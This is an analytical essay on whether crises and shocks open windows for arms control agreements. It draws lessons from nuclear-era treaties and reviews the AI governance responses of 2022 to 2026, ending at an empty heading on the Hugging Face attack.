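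*You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that the Soviet test of 1949 closed the window. It seems to have closed about three years earlier. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope of a deal and, like Moscow, was negotiating for propaganda. The best opportunity was probably around December 1945, when Stalin agreed to create the UN commission. Over the next three months, news broke of a Soviet spy ring, Moscow failed to withdraw its troops from Iran on time, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. By the time the United States formally presented its plan, ten months after Hiroshima, much of the trust it needed had gone.

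The first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, was also a shock, and it sped up the arms race. The United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb, and the two countries' combined arsenal grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

The comparison with AI has limits. Governments ran the early atomic programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. Bomb factories are also easier to find than training runs. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. This may make AI harder to limit, because the later agreements between Washington and Moscow came when each could already destroy the other.

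### Cuba, the hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the superpowers came close to war. Both governments feared the same outcome, so the crisis is the best evidence that shared alarm can lead rivals to an agreement.

The hotline is the clearest result of the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, a long letter from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. American officials had suggested better communications before the crisis, but the two sides would probably not have agreed so soon without it. The link cost little, limited no weapons and favoured neither side.

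The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 went further, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowing them underground. American, British and Soviet negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, well before the crisis, after years of public worry about fallout. They had got stuck on inspections because nobody could then reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake at a distance.

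The record of offers suggests that the crisis did more than hasten a treaty that was already coming. Before it, the Soviet Union had turned down three Western offers of a ban limited to tests that others could detect from afar, which would have avoided the argument over inspections. President Eisenhower offered a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, did so again in 1961. In August 1962, the American and British delegations proposed a complete draft treaty covering tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

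Khrushchev announced in July 1963 that he would accept such a ban, and negotiators finished the treaty in ten days, working largely from the 1962 draft. Within a year, he had refused and then accepted very similar terms, with a frightening crisis in between. This is close to the best evidence diplomatic history offers for the claim about windows, though it falls short of what the claim needs.

It still isn't proof, because other things had changed too. Moscow's quarrel with Beijing was becoming an open break, which gave Khrushchev a reason to seek better relations with the West. Both superpowers had also just finished huge series of tests, with more nuclear explosions in 1962 than in any other year. Each side therefore had less need for another round in the atmosphere, which made a ban easier to accept and partly explains the treaty.

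The Cuban missile crisis did not lead to a ban on all nuclear tests, though the United States and the Soviet Union came close in the months after it. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans lowered their demand to seven, but they never agreed on a number. The partial ban they signed instead left weapons programmes largely intact, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it.

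Alarm can also push states away from agreement. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union ended a three-year pause in nuclear testing less than three weeks after the Berlin Wall went up. The Cuban missile crisis may have had a different effect because it ended in a negotiated settlement, which gave both leaders some reason to think they could reach agreements with each other.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is only weakly linked to the Cuban crisis, though it is sometimes listed among the agreements that came out of it. The UN General Assembly had called for such a treaty in 1961, and China's first nuclear test in October 1964 was a more relevant shock. A major obstacle was an American plan for a joint NATO nuclear fleet, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. The negotiations moved quickly only after the United States dropped the plan.

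The United States and the Soviet Union were both alarmed about the spread of nuclear weapons, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained other countries. Besides access to civilian nuclear technology, those countries obtained only a vague promise of disarmament talks and a 25-year limit on the treaty's initial term. If an AI accident frightens the United States and China equally, they may find it easier to agree on limits for everyone else than for themselves.

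### Antarctica and outer space

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 are the usual examples of rules that states accepted before anyone knew who would gain. Neither followed an obvious disaster.

Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to make them later. The Antarctic Treaty froze these positions, so nothing a country did there while the treaty was in force could strengthen its claim. It also banned military bases and nuclear explosions and let members inspect each other's stations at any time.

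Under the Outer Space Treaty, no country may put nuclear weapons in orbit, build military bases on the Moon or claim any part of it. The treaty opened for signature in January 1967, when neither superpower had put anyone on the Moon and either might have got there first.

Uncertainty about who will gain and low immediate value both predict early agreement, but the Outer Space Treaty helps separate their effects. The superpowers were equally unsure who would lead in each military use of space, yet they gave up only some of those uses. They kept spy satellites and missiles that fly through space, which were extremely useful, and gave up bombs in orbit, which would have been less accurate and harder to control than missiles on the ground. Scharre and Lamberth likewise think that bans on weapons in new places have worked only where the weapons had little military value and the line between banned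 and allowed weapons was clear.

The timing also counts against uncertainty as the main explanation. Until 1963 the Soviet Union refused to discuss a ban on weapons in orbit separately from American missile bases abroad. It dropped this condition within weeks of signing the test ban. Relations had improved in those weeks, but nobody had learned much about who would win in space. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that successful Cold War agreements made further ones more likely, and this looks like an example.

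In Antarctica, uncertainty probably helped to freeze the territorial claims, because nobody could be sure whose claim would prevail. But agreement became harder once governments began to think the continent's minerals might be valuable. They spent most of the 1980s negotiating rules for mining and adopted a convention in 1988. Australia and France then refused to join it, and in 1991 the Antarctic Treaty's members banned mining instead. They gave up little by doing so, because nobody was close to making money from mining there.

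The agreement to share the benefits of lunar resources, which the UN adopted in 1979, followed a similar pattern. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union joined. Although nobody knew who would profit from the Moon, both superpowers could guess that they would.

So these treaties only weakly support the veil of uncertainty argument. Advanced AI resembles Antarctica in that nobody knows who will gain most from it, but differs in that governments and companies already think it is worth fighting over.

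### Banning weapons before they exist

Governments can also act before the stakes rise by regulating a weapon that armies have not yet used. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. They chose a short term because they expected steerable, more accurate balloons soon.

By the second Hague conference, in 1907, countries had a better idea of who would benefit from the ban. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed renewing it. Britain had refused to join in 1899 but now wanted to extend the ban, because aircraft might threaten its naval supremacy. Most of the leading powers did not accept the renewal. This fits the veil of uncertainty quite well, since governments took sides as they worked out whom the rule would favour. But aircraft had also become more valuable by then, so we can't separate the two explanations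 in this case either. A short AI agreement could fail at renewal in the same way.

The ban on blinding lasers was more successful. Sweden and Switzerland proposed it in 1986, when most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The Red Cross compared them to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Interest grew in early 1995, when two lasers that could blind people went on sale, and governments adopted the ban that October. Campaigners had created alarm without a disaster. They also asked for little, because the ban still allows lasers that dazzle soldiers temporarily.

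Some scholars of the laws of war argue that early rules are worth having even when they fail, because later rules can build on them. Their best example is the 1868 ban on exploding bullets. It did not cover bullets that expand inside the body, which Britain began making in India in the 1890s. But other governments could argue that the new bullets broke the spirit of the old ban, and in 1899 they banned expanding bullets too, though Britain did not accept the ban until 1907.

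The scholars make the same case for the balloon ban, but it is much less convincing. Governments did not agree on a full set of rules for bombing targets on land until 1977, long after air raids had killed hundreds of thousands of people. If a failed rule counts as a success whenever someone builds on it decades later, it is hard to see what would count as a failure. Governments also may not have decades to agree on rules for AI.

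Scharre and Lamberth are more cautious about early bans because states tend to guess wrong about how a technology will develop. For example, the 1899 ban on gas-filled projectiles did not cover gas released from canisters, which Germany exploited in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth recommend rules based on a weapon's intended purpose rather than its technical details. They also doubt that governments could agree on what "no AI" would mean, and think limits on specific military uses are more promising. A limit on the most capable general systems would not fit this advice well, because such systems have no single purpose.

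### The Iran deal

Leicht's model for AI diplomacy is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The dispute behind that agreement began in 2002, when opponents of the Iranian government revealed secret nuclear facilities. Years of inspections, sanctions and failed talks followed, so the original shock does not explain why a deal became possible in 2015.

The main changes were that sanctions had cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half and the United States had stopped insisting that Iran give up uranium enrichment completely. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years, far below the 90% or so that bombs typically use. It also cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and accepted extensive inspections. The American government estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make material for a bomb from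 two or three months to about a year.

The Iran nuclear deal took effect in January 2016, and President Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, report that his administration objected that the nuclear limits were weak and that the deal did not limit Iran's missiles or its role in regional conflicts. Critics also doubted that inspectors could find every secret site. Inspectors reported that Iran kept to the terms at first, but it gradually stopped as American sanctions tightened. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions came back into force that September.

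The narrow scope probably made the deal possible, since adding missiles and regional wars would have given every party more terms to reject. But it also let opponents criticize the deal for what it left out. An AI agreement limited to cyberattacks would be open to the same criticism from anyone more worried about weapons or jobs.

The Iran nuclear deal was also not a binding agreement in the sense used here. Nobody signed it, and the State Department described it as a set of political commitments, though the Security Council endorsed it. This let President Obama avoid a Senate vote he would almost certainly have lost, but his successor could leave just as easily. An AI deal made in a hurry would face the same trade-off between being easy to join and being hard to leave.

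### What eighty years of agreements suggest

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in 128 arms control agreements dating from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40% had no oversight. Seventeen agreements with independent verification appeared in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of the two was New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 without a successor. The study came out of a two-day research event, so its counts deserve some caution.

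Wan and colleagues conclude that verified agreements need mutual trust at a time when both sides are highly vulnerable, and that this window has closed. They also think a comparable one may be approaching for military AI. Judging by the dates, at least some of the agreements may have a simpler explanation. The surge in agreements came as the Soviet Union weakened and then collapsed, when Moscow could no longer afford the competition and Washington feared it less. On this explanation, changes in costs and power again made agreement possible, without an accident or near miss.

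Wan and colleagues suggest that other states negotiate without the great powers for now. In 2007, after talks that required consensus had stalled, a group of states began separate negotiations to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. They agreed on the goal first, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. The resulting convention has 111 members, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons in their war. Wan and colleagues argue that the convention has still damaged the reputation of countries that use them. However, a treaty on advanced AI without the United States and China would leave out nearly everything it was meant to limit.

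How much verification a treaty needs is less settled. Wasil and colleagues consider it essential. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while belonging to a treaty that banned one. The treaty provided for no inspections, so it took defectors to expose the programme. Scharre and Lamberth note that the 1922 naval treaty had no inspections either, perhaps because anyone could see a battleship under construction. Rivals need some way to notice cheating, whether or not the treaty provides it. An AI training run seems easier to hide than a battleship, and closer in that respect to the Soviet programme.

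### Which route each case supports

| Case | Shock beforehand | Had a party refused similar terms? | Route with the best support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty, 1922 | World war, three years earlier | No comparable offer | Changed costs |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Hiroshima | Both sides refused at the time | Shared alarm, which failed |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | None | Yes, an American plan in 1948 | Low value, with some help from the veil |
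| Hotline, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis | No | Shared alarm |
| Test ban, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis | Yes, two months before the crisis | Shared alarm, helped by lower costs |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Cuba, indirectly | Yes, until 1963 | Low value and better relations |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | China's nuclear test | Yes, over NATO nuclear plans | Shared alarm about other countries |
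| Iran deal, 2015 | None recent | Yes, for years | Changed costs |

Shared alarm led to the quickest agreements, but these required the superpowers to give up little. It failed to produce an agreement in 1946, when the United States would have had to give up the atomic bomb, the weapon that put it ahead. The United States and Britain gave up far more in 1922, when they scrapped warships they had already paid for. A gradual change in what the two governments could afford made this possible, and no single event forced it.

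In none of these cases did the veil of uncertainty lead rivals to limit something they already considered decisive. That doesn't refute the theory, because governments have rarely attempted such limits while they were still uncertain who would have the advantage. In 1946, for example, everyone already knew who had the bomb.

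## Statistical studies of shocks and agreements

Chernobyl, the ozone hole and the Cuban missile crisis are famous partly because treaties followed them, and shocks that led to no agreement are easier to forget. In November 1979, a training tape made American warning computers show a massive Soviet missile attack. Newspapers reported the false alarm within days, but no agreement followed, and hardly anyone discusses it as a missed opportunity.

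Picking cases in a way that depends on how they turned out is called case-selection bias. The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how much difference it can make:

| | Treaty within two years | No treaty | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 shocks | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| The 15 shocks that people remember | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| 400 similar periods without a shock | 32 | 368 | 8% |

In this example, 10% of shocks lead to treaties, though someone who studied only the remembered shocks would think that most do. The 10% means little without the baseline in the last row. Governments sign treaties in 8% of quiet periods, so a shock adds only two percentage points.

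Allowing a long gap between a shock and a treaty is also misleading. Suppose shocks happen at random, about once every three years, and have no effect on treaties. If researchers credit a shock with any treaty in the following five years, they will still credit shocks with about 81% of treaties.

The remedy is to include cases that produced no agreement. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) does this on a small scale by comparing the Soviet-American nuclear competition, where the two sides negotiated for decades, with a 19th-century naval race between Britain and France, where they never negotiated. Two cases can suggest explanations, but estimating how often shocks lead to agreements requires a larger sample.

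### Why rivals so rarely limit their weapons

Rivals could often save money by agreeing to the balance of power that an arms race would give them anyway. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think the main obstacle to such agreements is that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose military secrets, which they call the transparency-security trade-off. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but they consider this incomplete because a government could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

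A simplified version of their model shows how it can block a deal. Suppose a government would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 5 if inspectors caught it. Cheating stops being worthwhile above about a 67% chance of detection. But the inspecting government also learns where its rival is weak. Suppose it gains 6 from keeping the deal, while exploiting what it learned would be worth 8 with perfect inspections and proportionally less with weaker ones. It will keep the deal only if the chance of detection is below 75%. Both sides would therefore keep the deal if the chance of detection were between about 67% and 75%. If the secrets were worth 10 instead of 8, the upper limit would fall to 60%, and no level of inspection would lead both sides to keep the deal.

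Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would always be possible, no matter how decisive the weapon. The other side would see any violation at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. This result is more hopeful than the Forethought example, in which a leader with a decisive advantage would break its promise, but it depends on perfect or nearly perfect monitoring, which nobody has for AI.

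A shock could ease the trade-off by making an arms race less attractive. In the simplified example, if a cheater who got caught lost 10 instead of 5, because both governments now dreaded an unrestrained race, a 50% chance of detection would be enough, and a deal would be possible even with the more valuable secrets. Shared alarm can therefore help even if inspection methods don't improve, though not if the secrets are valuable enough.

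Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this because he feared for his life. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

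Between the world wars, governments limited battleships, which spies could easily see under construction, but not aircraft or armies. Limits on those would have needed inspections because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed its low stocks of war material, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to help against Germany.

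Two rounds of talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty offer the clearest comparison. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", which the Soviet Union rejected and American officials later decided they couldn't accept either. In the second round, the Americans proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was banned without revealing details of the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership also concluded that inspections would embarrass its military more than weaken it. The two countries signed the treaty in December 1987.

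The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. They may be a smaller share of all arms races, because the Cold War was extraordinarily expensive. Coe and Vaynman do not count how many arms races ended in agreements, so their work is more useful for understanding why agreements are difficult than for estimating how often they happen. The INF comparison is still useful because the same two governments first failed to reach an agreement and then succeeded on the same subject.

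AI looks more like the aircraft of the 1920s than the battleships of that decade. Satellites can spot a large data centre but can't show whether its chips are training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. Coe and Vaynman likewise expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyberweapons. The AI version of the missile sensor would be a device that reported a forbidden training run without revealing anything else about the model. Governments would need to have it ready before a shock.

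### New leaders

Jane Vaynman has also studied when rivals do reach agreements. Her book, *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which is fewer than one a year. It uses a broad definition that includes terms winners imposed on losers, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles.

Political scientists usually think that doubt about a rival's intentions makes cooperation harder. Vaynman argues that doubt can help if a government was previously confident that its rival would cheat. Suppose a deal with an honest rival is worth 10 to a government, and a deal with a cheat costs it 3 with good inspections. If the government is 90% sure that its rival will cheat, signing is worth −1.7 on average, so it refuses. If a new leader takes over in the rival country and the estimate falls to 70%, signing is worth 0.9, so the government signs even though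 it still expects cheating. Vaynman calls this pathway "risking". Without inspections, a deal with a cheat might cost the government 10, and it would refuse in both situations.

In her other pathway, "hedging", governments that trust each other to cooperate can do without a formal agreement and avoid the burden of even light monitoring. When political upheaval makes one of them less predictable, they have a reason to write the rules down and exchange some information.

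Vaynman (2014) tested these ideas in a dissertation of the same name, using a dataset of agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Changes of leader and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other causes. This comes much closer to testing for windows than a collection of famous treaties does, because the comparison includes times when nothing happened. However, leaders don't change at random. A lost war or an economic crisis can bring down a government and also make an arms race unaffordable, and statistical controls can't easily separate the two completely. Agreements are also so rare that even if the rate doubled, most new leaders would not make one.

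Vaynman thinks each side's doubts about the other probably made the INF Treaty possible. In September 1987, American officials were still disputing whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, meant for American policy. But the Soviet economy was also in trouble, and the inspection proposals had improved, so the treaty fits several explanations.

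If Vaynman is right, the next good opportunity for an AI agreement might come from an election or a succession rather than an accident. Negotiators could prepare for an election, but its approach can also disrupt talks already under way. *Re-election and Renegotiation*, a game-theoretic study, models a government that might lose office during negotiations and whose successor would use any signed agreement as the starting point for renegotiation. The threat of replacement can make agreement more likely or cause the talks to fail, depending on what the governments and voters want.

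### Hawks, doves and the Senate

The kind of leader may matter as much as the change. Americans often say that only a hawk like Richard Nixon could have opened relations with communist China, because nobody suspected him of being soft. The same reasoning should apply to treaties that senators can't easily judge for themselves. Suppose that half of all proposed treaties are good, that a hawkish president supports 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, and that a dovish president supports all of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. A senator who knows only that the president supports a treaty should think it has an 89% chance of being good if the president is a hawk, but a 59% chance if the president is a dove.

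Kreps, Saunders and Schultz note in *The Ratification Premium* that some studies find leaders acting against type, while others find them behaving as expected. There is also a logical problem, because if hawks regularly made peace, people would stop thinking of them as hawks. *The Ratification Premium* accepts that doves face a credibility gap when they propose arms reductions, but argues that they can close it by winning the support of well-informed legislators.

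That support can be expensive. While seeking votes for New START in 2010, President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the American nuclear weapons complex, and the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. A president known for worrying about AI might have to promise more money for military AI to win Senate approval for a treaty that limits it. Trump, who talks about winning the AI race, would have less need to prove that he wasn't conceding it. But a hawkish president's advantage in the Senate only matters if he negotiates a treaty.

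### How international organisations respond

Studies of international organisations have larger samples, but they measure the organisations' activity rather than treaties between rivals. *Stability and change in international policy-making* (Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues, 2016) analysed nearly 20,000 decisions made between 1980 and 2015 by five organisations that each deal with many subjects. It tracked how the organisations' attention shifted between those subjects.

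The results fit what political scientists call punctuated equilibrium, in which long periods of stability alternate with short bursts of change. In *Policy punctuations in global governance*, Lundgren, Sommerer and Tallberg report high kurtosis for all five organisations, meaning that very small and very large changes are both more common than on a bell curve. On a bell curve, about one change in 16,000 would be at least four standard deviations from the average.

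This partly supports the idea that opportunities come in bursts, but it doesn't show that outside shocks cause them. If an organisation is slow to act, pressure can build up over years and then produce a large change after a minor event, or without any particular trigger. A shift in an organisation's agenda is also far easier to achieve than a treaty limiting a powerful member.

Debre and Dijkstra (2021), in *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, studied a single shock. They searched the websites of 75 organisations for what each did between March and June 2020, and scored the responses from 0 to 5:

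| Response | Organisations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only statements | 22 | International Whaling Commission |
| Used existing tools or kept to existing tasks | 35 | World Trade Organization |
| Took on new tasks or created new tools | 18 | European Union |

A large staff and a broad remit best predicted a strong response. Organisations whose staff could propose policies may also have done more, but the evidence for this was weaker. Having both the United States and China as members made no significant difference, perhaps because staff took many of the early decisions before governments could block them.

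About a quarter of the organisations expanded during a worldwide emergency. This sample is much better than one drawn from success stories, since it includes the organisations that did nothing. But it has no quiet period for comparison, so some of the 18 organisations that expanded might have done so in an ordinary spring too. Debre and Dijkstra also assume that the window had closed by the end of June 2020, which they could not test because they stopped collecting data then. Governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty 18 months later.

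Expansion need not involve new thinking either. *Global social policy ideas in the COVID-19 crisis* examines four organisations, including WHO and the World Bank, and finds that they saw the pandemic as confirmation of what they already recommended. This largely fits Kingdon's theory, in which solutions usually exist before the problems they are applied to. The importance of staff is discouraging for AI agreements, because AI has no comparable international body.

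### How long negotiation and ratification take

Treaty negotiations vary enormously in length. India and Sri Lanka concluded a trade agreement in 1998 after 26 days, while the Doha Round of world trade talks was still unfinished after ten years (VoxEU, *Why do trade negotiations take so long*). Moser and Rose's *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* analysed 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and found that talks lasted longer when they involved more countries or countries from different regions. Talks between only the United States and China would have the advantage of involving few countries, but the two are in different regions and also differ in other ways.

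Gilligan and Simonelli built a broader dataset, introduced in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, that records how long talks on 170 agreements lasted, how many states took part and who made the first proposal. Simonelli's *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (2011) used data on 168 agreements and found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer but talks on other subjects were shorter. The security talks may have taken longer because organisations step in on the problems that governments find hardest. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a UN draft would speed up an AI treaty if governments regarded the treaty as an arms agreement.

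Data on completed agreements also understate how long a new negotiation is likely to take. Suppose six out of ten negotiations finish after an average of three years, and the other four are still going after ten. A dataset of agreements would give an average of three years, but a government starting talks would have a 40% chance of still having no agreement after ten years.

Ratification adds more time. Between 1972 and 2010, Washington and Moscow signed nine bilateral nuclear treaties that needed the Senate's approval, not counting protocols:

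| Treaty | Signed | Time until it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | 4 months |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | 16 years |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 1976 | 14 years |
| SALT II | 1979 | Never |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | 6 months |
| START I | 1991 | 40 months |
| START II | 1993 | Never |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | 12 months |
| New START | 2010 | 10 months |

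The median is 40 months. The list includes every treaty that was signed, even those that later failed, but leaves out talks that never reached signature. The delays matter less than they seem to because a signed treaty can influence behaviour before it takes effect. In 1976, the US and Soviet governments said they would observe the limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 14 years before the treaty took effect.

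If an AI shock held governments' attention for six months, they would almost certainly need a nearly finished text to sign anything substantial. Even a year would be tight. New START took about a year to negotiate and another ten months to bring into force, even though Washington and Moscow had been inspecting each other's missiles since 1988. The United States and China have no similar experience of inspecting each other's AI.

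### The missing test

None of these studies directly tests whether disasters and crises raise the rate of treaty-making. Vaynman's dissertation comes closest, but it looks at new leaders and unrest. For a proper test, researchers would first list the shocks that passed a fixed threshold, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage, without looking at what followed. They would then compare how often governments adopted binding agreements on the same subject after a shock and in similar periods without one. They would also need to record whether talks were already under way.

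Oil spills would be a good first case to study statistically. They happen at unpredictable times, people have kept records of large tanker spills for decades, and governments have signed many agreements on marine pollution. The results might not carry over to weapons or AI, but they could at least show whether shocks can lead to agreements.

The test would have to follow each subject for years after the shock. If shocks open windows, the rate of agreement should rise and then return to normal. If they only hasten treaties that were coming anyway, the rate should later drop below normal, because governments will have already signed those treaties. If the rate stays high, the change was permanent and not a window.

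Sample size would be the main difficulty. If governments normally have a 5% chance of adopting an agreement within two years and a shock doubles it, researchers would need about 430 shocks and as many quiet periods for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a shock tripled the chance, they would need about 140 of each. Samples this large might be feasible for agreements on pollution or disease, but probably not for limits on a technology that rivals consider decisive, because there have been so few such agreements.

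## What followed the AI shocks of 2022 to 2026

There have been four obvious AI shocks since 2022, far too few for a statistical test, but at least they include one that led to nothing. None of the four has produced a binding agreement between the United States and China.

| Shock | Route it could have opened | First result between governments | Binding? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Shared alarm | Bletchley Declaration | No | 11 months |
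| DeepSeek's R1 model, January 2025 | Veil of uncertainty | None | | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Shared alarm | American announcement of a protocol with China | No | About a month |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Shared alarm | US-China dialogue and incident channel | No | About ten weeks |

### ChatGPT and the Bletchley Declaration

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It caused no disaster, so it wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense. Alarm grew over the next six months, as OpenAI released a much better model and prominent researchers said publicly that they were worried. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. About a week later, Britain announced a summit on AI safety.

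The summit met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they promised to study the risks together and meet again. The declaration set no limits and created no obligations. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. That agreement had more practical effect, but China wasn't in the group.

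ChatGPT was probably the main reason the Bletchley summit happened. A year earlier, so many governments would probably not have signed a statement about catastrophic risks from AI. But the declaration required almost nothing of them, and the mood behind it didn't last. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) describes "whiplash" between Bletchley and the Paris summit of February 2025, where the organisers replaced "AI Safety" in the title with "AI Action". Many attendees thought the Paris summit was more like a trade show than a forum on managing AI. Britain and the United States also renamed their AI safety institutes that year.

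Two weeks after Bletchley, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, a less famous result of 2023 that matters more for judging what happened in 2026. Their officials met only once before Biden left office, in Geneva in May 2024, and issued no joint statement. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political understanding with no means of verification. The dialogue that Trump and Xi set up in 2026 is therefore not the first between the two governments on AI.

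### A binding treaty that needed no shock

The first binding treaty devoted to AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU. The Council began studying the idea in 2019. Its negotiating committee first met in April 2022, almost eight months before ChatGPT came out. The Council adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. China took no part in the talks.

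The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, or when companies use it on their behalf. Each government can choose how to deal with risks from other companies. The convention does not apply to national defence, and it lets governments leave out their national security work and most research. It comes closest to restraining dangerous AI by requiring governments to assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but a government could meet all these requirements and still race to build superintelligence.

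The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. A year after it opened for signature, it still didn't have the required ratifications.

This treaty can't be attributed to a shock. ChatGPT may have made the talks more prominent, but they were under way before its release, and the Council had been working towards a legal instrument for years. Governments can therefore conclude a binding AI agreement without a shock if it requires little of the countries that lead in AI. Those countries have not yet accepted a more demanding agreement, even after four shocks. This is only one case, but it fits the older ones, in which what a treaty required of its members usually mattered more than how frightened they were.

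### DeepSeek, a shock about who was ahead

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to matching OpenAI's o1 on many tests, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. A week later the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, because investors doubted that leading in AI required so many of its chips.

R1 weakened the common belief that American companies had a comfortable lead, but it hurt nobody and didn't make AI seem more dangerous. This makes it the closest thing to a natural test of the veil of uncertainty. If governments agree more easily when they don't know who will win, the months after R1 should have been a good time for a deal.

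In February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's fairly mild statement, although China and dozens of other countries signed it. In July, the Trump administration published its AI strategy under the title "Winning the Race". The same month, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, in which the United States showed no interest.

This does not count as a fair refutation, because the US administration changed at the same time as the shock. Trump took office on the day DeepSeek released R1 and immediately revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. His administration would probably have refused the Paris statement even without R1. The veil also requires both sides to prefer a safe share to a gamble, and nothing suggests that either government did in 2025.

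The reaction fits the race models better than it fits Young's account. R1's release publicly showed that two competitors were nearly level, and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, such news can make both competitors hurry.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Claude Mythos Preview raised fears about cyberattacks in April 2026. Trump was already due to visit Beijing, so the two governments had a meeting scheduled where they could discuss the risk.

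The summit of 13 to 15 May made little use of the opportunity. Its main products were a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that the boards left the hardest questions "outside the room", including AI, advanced chips, export controls and Taiwan. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026), however, thought the meeting had helped to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue".

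That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such a protocol would mainly restrain others rather than the two rivals, which makes it one of the easier deals for them to want. But neither government mentioned the protocol when they published the results of their next summit, in September.

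The clearest American response to the cyber fears was a domestic measure, June's executive order on voluntary access to new models. In mid-2026, Chesterman saw signs that these fears were making governments less reluctant to draw red lines around uncontrollable AI. The evidence for such a change was still limited. Mythos put AI on the agenda of the two most powerful governments, but this had led to no published text by the end of June.

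### The Hugging Face attack

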